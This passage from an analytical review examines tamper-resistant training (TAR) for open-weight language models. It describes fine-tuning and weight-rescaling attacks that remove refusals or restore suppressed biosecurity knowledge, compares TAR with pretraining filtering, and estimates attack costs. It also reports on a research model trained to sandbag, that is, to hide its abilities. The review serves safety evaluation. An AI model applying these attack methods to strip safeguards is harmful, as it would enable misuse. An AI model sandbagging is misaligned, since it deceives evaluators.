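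However, the test used a learning rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lower rate that the simulated attackers used, and training at higher rates may give a different result. The paper also gives no economics score for the original model before or after the same training, so some of the five-point gain may be ability that TAR removed and fine-tuning restored. Because the questions are multiple choice, the experiment doesn't show whether the adapted model can write about economics.

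Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that in biology, when TAR keeps forget accuracy low after an attack, retain accuracy is also low. Many of the other safeguards left general ability high in preliminary tests. They consider the loss acceptable because the defender doesn't care how well an attacked model works, and preserving its quality is the attacker's responsibility.

This is reasonable against an actual attacker, because a model that can't form sentences can't help anyone make a weapon, whatever the cause. *TamperBench* similarly counts an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability.

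But the argument assumes that only attackers' models will break. TAR's simulated attack is ordinary training on biology text, and the procedure is the same whatever someone's reason for running it. A publisher that fine-tunes the model on a cell biology textbook does much the same thing as the attacks TAR trains the model to resist. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that harmless users must keep forget-set material out of their data or risk a model that performs poorly, and that this could make the method harder to use in practice.

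That advice would be hard to follow. A hospital, a school or a drug company can't leave biology out of its data, and a company with a large mixed collection of documents may not know how much biology it contains. The paper doesn't report how much forget-set text it takes to ruin a model. If a few percent is enough, the problem would affect many users who have no particular interest in biology.

Attackers can also avoid the damage more easily than ordinary users. They expect the safeguard, so they can repeat a failed run, stabilize the first updates or switch to LoRA. A teacher who fine-tunes the model into a biology tutor and gets fragments of code would more likely blame the data or the software and give up. Some ordinary users would avoid the collapse by chance because they use LoRA to save memory, but they would probably also remove the safeguard.

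Restricting a narrower subject than cellular biology would affect fewer of these users. Another possible remedy is to add a second retain loss, computed on the model after the simulated attack, so that training also rewards general ability at that point. Tamirisa and colleagues name high retain accuracy after attacks as a goal for future work, but it may be hard to reach. If TAR resists attacks mainly by making the model collapse, a loss that penalizes the collapse would also weaken the safeguard.

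## Testing a TAR model and comparing it with alternatives

Anyone deciding whether a TAR model is safe to release has to attack that particular model rather than rely on the averages in the original paper. The failures Qi and colleagues found are a good guide to what the test should include.

### What to check before relying on a TAR model

The tester should first write down which attacks and budgets are in scope. A claim such as "resists 500 steps" is incomplete, because one attacker's step may use 16 passages and another's 64, and the passages may differ in length. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as ways to measure an attack. A budget should also give the number of attempts and the data the attacker can get. Reasonable budgets vary widely. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss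 before its release and assumed a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time. That would buy far more than the 500 steps in TAR's example.

Each attack then needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose an attack works in 30% of runs. An attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). A tester who runs the attack only once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and would need nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Even five failures in a row are fairly weak evidence that the model resists the attack, since an attack that works in 45% of runs would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time.

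The report on the test should give the worst result beside the mean. In another invented example, 24 attacks end at 28% accuracy on the biosecurity questions and two end at 60%. The mean is

(24 × 28 + 2 × 60) / 26 = 30.5%

Guessing scores 25% and the original model scores 70.5%, so judging by the mean, attackers appear to recover 12% of the original model's lead over guessing. An attacker who uses one of the two successful attacks recovers 77%. Adding 24 more attacks that end at 28% would lower the mean to 29.3% without making the model any safer. The headline averages that Tamirisa and colleagues report have this weakness. The mean is still worth reporting because it gives some idea of how long an attacker would have to search.

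Some of the attacks should target TAR specifically. These include fine-tuning with LoRA, training on text that the defender never used, and keeping training stable in its first steps. An automated search over attack settings helps, but it only varies the settings that the tester thought to include.

The test also needs written answers and several question formats, because knowledge can stay hidden in a model, as it did in TAR-Bio-v1. On the WMDP biosecurity questions, a model that knows no biology may also score far above the 25% expected from guessing, just by comparing the four options. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy on these questions, and that three language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the options.

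If an attack on a TAR model raises its accuracy from 28% to 45%, the model may have recovered its ability to use these cues but little knowledge of biology. A score near 25% suggests that the model can't even use the cues, which fits the other evidence that TAR disrupts processing in general. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also made a version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together, and the program compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer. Both sets would be useful in a test of TAR.

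The tester should measure general ability both before and after each attack. In one case from *TamperBench*, a search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B set no limit on lost ability, and the resulting model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. An automated judge rated that model harmful, but it would be much less useful to an attacker.

### How TAR ranked in TamperBench

*TamperBench* runs several of these checks for refusal. It applies nine attacks to each of 21 open-weight models with up to about eight billion parameters. Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text, and six fine-tune it on harmful conversations, varying the method, language and framing. The ninth perturbs the model's internal representations of a prompt without changing the weights. The fine-tuning attacks use 1,350 examples and run for up to 1,024 steps.

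Five of the 21 models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the developers of different defenses released. TAR's was the most resistant of the five. The table compares it with the ordinary model and with CRL, the only other defense that showed some improvement. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the two judges are different programs that score the same kind of answer.

| Model | Worst-case harmfulness, first judge | Average harmfulness after malicious attacks, second judge | Requests refused after malicious attacks | MMLU-Pro, pre-attack |
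|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 0.88 | 0.76 | 10% | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.70 | about 9–13% | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 0.41 | 38% | 18% |

TAR's best result here is its refusal rate. After malicious attacks, its model still refused more than a third of harmful requests, while the other models refused about a tenth. But part of TAR's advantage probably comes from its low general ability, since both judges score vague or unconvincing answers lower.

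The limit on lost ability also works differently for a model as weak as the TAR model. An attack may lower its score by at most a tenth, which is 1.8 points, or about ten of the test's 560 questions. This keeps the attacked model's score close to that of the released model, which has already lost more than half of the original model's score.

It is also unclear which TAR model *TamperBench* tested. The paper says the low score agrees with TAR's reported drop in MMLU accuracy, but it cites the figures for the biosecurity model. If the results in the table come from that model, they measure refusal in a model that TAR had trained to lack knowledge of biology, and would be weak evidence about TAR's refusal version.

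The benchmark's developers also trained their own models with seven defenses, including TAR. With four of the other six, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the ordinary model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and attackers could still raise harmfulness to 0.70 or more. TAR's improvement of 0.06 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is small but larger than most of these methods achieved.

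Another experiment shows how much the attack budget matters. The developers used a simplified TAR whose simulated attacker takes a single step. They tuned its settings against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples. Harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct under this attack fell from 0.39 to 0.22, but every version they tested still scored at least 0.82 against a full-strength LoRA attack. Reporting only the first result would be truthful but could mislead readers about the model's resistance to stronger attacks.

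*TamperBench* does not rank defenses that restrict a model's knowledge, the area where TAR's own results are strongest. The closest equivalent for these defenses is Che and colleagues' comparison of eight unlearning methods.

### TAR models trained by other groups

Other groups have trained their own TAR models, so the evidence no longer comes only from the original releases. *LLM GAT*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains 64 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with reduced biology knowledge, which appear to come from Che and colleagues' study. Researchers can attack these models without paying to train them.

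Kuo and colleagues attacked their refusal model without fine-tuning it, and the attacks succeeded 9% to 62% of the time, depending on the attack and the set of requests. They also found that harmful and harmless requests produced more clearly separated internal activations in the TAR model than in the ordinary model or in one protected with SEAM, a defense meant to make a model destroy its own abilities under harmful fine-tuning. They suggest that this separation helps the TAR model recognize harmful requests, but they compared only three models, and the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

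TAR can also preserve behavior that developers wouldn't want in a released model. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model trained to sandbag, or perform below its ability on selected tasks, so that other researchers could practice detecting hidden abilities. At first, fine-tuning on almost any data, even unrelated text, weakened the sandbagging. The developers then added a TAR stage with simulated fine-tuning attacks using three kinds of data. On average, the final model resisted attempts to bring out its hidden ability better than every baseline.

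This is encouraging evidence that the method works beyond its original uses, but the test conditions were favorable because the simulated attacks used the same kinds of training data as the later attempts, though not the same examples. The result also shows that a technique for making good behavior hard to remove can be used to preserve bad behavior.

Vergara has published two TAR models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their names suggest that one restricts the knowledge tested by WMDP and the other concerns something called "evilmath". The models are evidence of continued interest in TAR, but without attack results they don't show how well it resists tampering.

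### Filtering hazardous text out of pretraining

TAR tries to make knowledge hard to recover once a model has learned it. The main alternative is to prevent the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full dataset and others on a version with text related to biological threats removed.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. A small language model can then classify the rest to determine which to remove. The strongest filter skips the second stage and removes every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training data, which inevitably includes some harmless biology.

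The table compares this filter with TAR's biosecurity model. The TAR column uses the final version of the paper.

| | TAR | Strongest pretraining filter |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | New 6.9-billion-parameter model without chat training |
| Pretraining | About 15 trillion tokens | 550 billion tokens |
| WMDP biosecurity accuracy without safeguard | 70.5% | 52.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity accuracy with safeguard, pre-attack | 28.1% | 39.9% |
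| Change in MMLU accuracy | −12.6 points | −1.7 points |
| Length of the reported attacks | 500 steps, roughly 10 million tokens | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens |
| Passages per step | Usually 64 | 16 |
| Attack runs | 26 attacks, three runs each | Two full fine-tuning runs and two with LoRA |

Filtering does far less damage to general performance. The average over MMLU and three other general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. With a milder filter, the model scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one.

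On the standard biosecurity questions, though, the filtered model scores 39.9% before any attack, higher than TAR's average of 35.2% after attack. This does not mean that the filtered model knows more, because it can probably still use cues in the answer options. On the version without visible options, it scored 24.4%, compared with 36.3% for the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted biology fine-tuning for the full 10,000 steps. They also report that fine-tuning on general text from Wikipedia quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biosecurity scores.

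The step counts don't show that filtering lasts 20 times as long as TAR. Each step in the filtering tests used fewer but much longer passages, so the longest attack had about 20 times as many steps but roughly 30 times as many tokens. The models also started with different amounts of knowledge, and the evaluations used different questions. Most importantly, the counts give the length of the tests rather than the point at which each defense fails. TAR withstood many of its 500-step attacks and failed against others of the same length. The filtering study used far fewer kinds of attack, so it was less likely to find a similar weakness.

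O'Brien and colleagues did not compare their method directly with TAR either, because they considered TAR delicate and computationally demanding. They also cited earlier findings that it resisted tampering weakly and had side effects. Their claim to outperform existing defenses by more than a factor of ten is based on comparisons with circuit breaking, with and without a related form of adversarial training.

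The compute needed for filtering and TAR is hard to compare because they are applied at different stages. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute for pretraining, a small addition for a company about to train a new model. Someone who wants to protect an existing model would have to repeat pretraining, and the budget for all the pretraining runs in the study was $476,000. TAR works on a finished model. If a 1,000-step attack takes 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, as Qi and colleagues estimated, TAR's 48,000 simulated attack steps take about 4 × 10¹⁹. That is about a sixth of the 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations that O'Brien and colleagues report for their most compute-intensive filter, so memory and the difficulty of getting the training to work are bigger obstacles for TAR than total compute.

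Filtered models could still use the answer when the researchers put a scientific abstract containing it in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning when the prompt also contained such an abstract. Filtering also seems to do little to make models refuse harmful requests, since a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or compliant.

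Partial filtering may do little even to limit what a model knows. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. After being trained to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction in biology data.

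Filtering looks like the better first choice for a developer who is training a new model and wants to restrict its knowledge of a scientific subject. It preserves much more general ability than TAR and held up in much longer tests. TAR makes more sense when retraining is impossible. It may also make sense as a second layer, although none of these studies tested the two together.

### Why missing information is not a guarantee

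The argument for filtering is that an attacker can't recover what a model never learned and has to teach it from scratch. Rosati and colleagues tested whether this can guarantee a minimum number of steps for any attack.

Information here means mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. It is measured between the model's weights and the hazardous dataset for filtering, and between the model's internal representations and the correct answers for unlearning.

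The simplest counterexample is a model with one weight, a. The input x is either −1 or 1, the correct answer is also x, and the model outputs a · x. At release a is 0, so the output is always 0. The attacker's loss is (a − 1)²/2, which has a gradient of −1 at a = 0. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 changes a to 1, and the model is then always right. Having no information about the task at release doesn't prevent fast recovery here, because the input already contains the answer in a form the model can use.

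A filtered language model could be in a similar but milder position. Training on general biology and chemistry may give it most of the concepts it needs to learn the missing facts quickly.

The second argument is that different weights can produce the same outputs, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. The information in the model is the same, but gradient descent may move much faster from one set of weights than from another. An attacker can switch to a faster set before starting to train the model, so any guarantee has to hold for the fastest set the attacker can reach.

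The result rules out only those guarantees that depend solely on mutual information at release, and it counts training updates but not the work needed to prepare the weights. For filtering, it assumes that the hazardous dataset is drawn independently of the safe data and everything else in the training process. The theorem doesn't imply that filtering fails to slow real attacks, and Rosati and colleagues say both filtering and unlearning can still be useful.

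They also tested the idea on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, training them for 293 steps on the biosecurity questions. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in the attack | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with rescaled weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

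Rescaling left each model's outputs unchanged at release. It removed the whole gap on the questions used in the attack and more than half of the gap on the held-out questions. It could also make the unfiltered model look as resistant as the filtered one.

The experiment by Rosati and colleagues shows that an attacker can make a model learn much faster with a change that takes little compute and that no ordinary test would detect. Their conclusion that the resistance reported for filtering is simply an artifact of how the weights represent the model goes further than these results. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one on held-out questions, though that gap is uncertain with only three runs. The unfiltered model was also tested only in its original form, although by their own argument both models should be compared in the forms that learn fastest.

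TAR trains directly against simulated attacks, so it doesn't depend on the claim that knowledge is absent. But none of those attacks starts by rewriting the weights, so a thorough test of a TAR model should also include an attack that does.

### What an attack costs

Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attacks on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour.

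A 500-step attack on TAR costs much less. Qi and colleagues estimate that it requires about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is roughly 13 minutes of processor time at the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured on their H100s. Real fine-tuning code is often several times less efficient, but the attack would still cost only a few dollars.

Good training data could cost an attacker much more than computing time does. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they think collecting hazardous text could require tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data would be a serious obstacle.

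If needing a specialized dataset is an obstacle for attackers, it protects a filtered model better than a TAR model. An attacker has to supply the facts that were filtered out of the first model's training data. With TAR-Bio-v2, fine-tuning on general text was sometimes enough to restore most of the lost accuracy, so an attacker might not need a specialized dataset.

### Whether anyone uses TAR

No developer appears to have released a production model trained with TAR, though a company could use the method without announcing it. The published TAR models are research models of about eight billion parameters, and none of the work discussed here mentions a commercial one.

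OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss, the best-documented large release. It filtered the pretraining data and trained the model to refuse unsafe requests, but Wallace and colleagues describe no attempt to make these safeguards tamper-resistant. They assumed that attackers could remove the refusals, and showed that further training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving the model's abilities. They then trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model was weaker overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk, and this finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

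That reasoning works only if the model is still acceptable after the full attack. Otherwise, the developer would need a safeguard that survives tampering or would have to keep the weights private. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running fine-tuning attacks on it before release.
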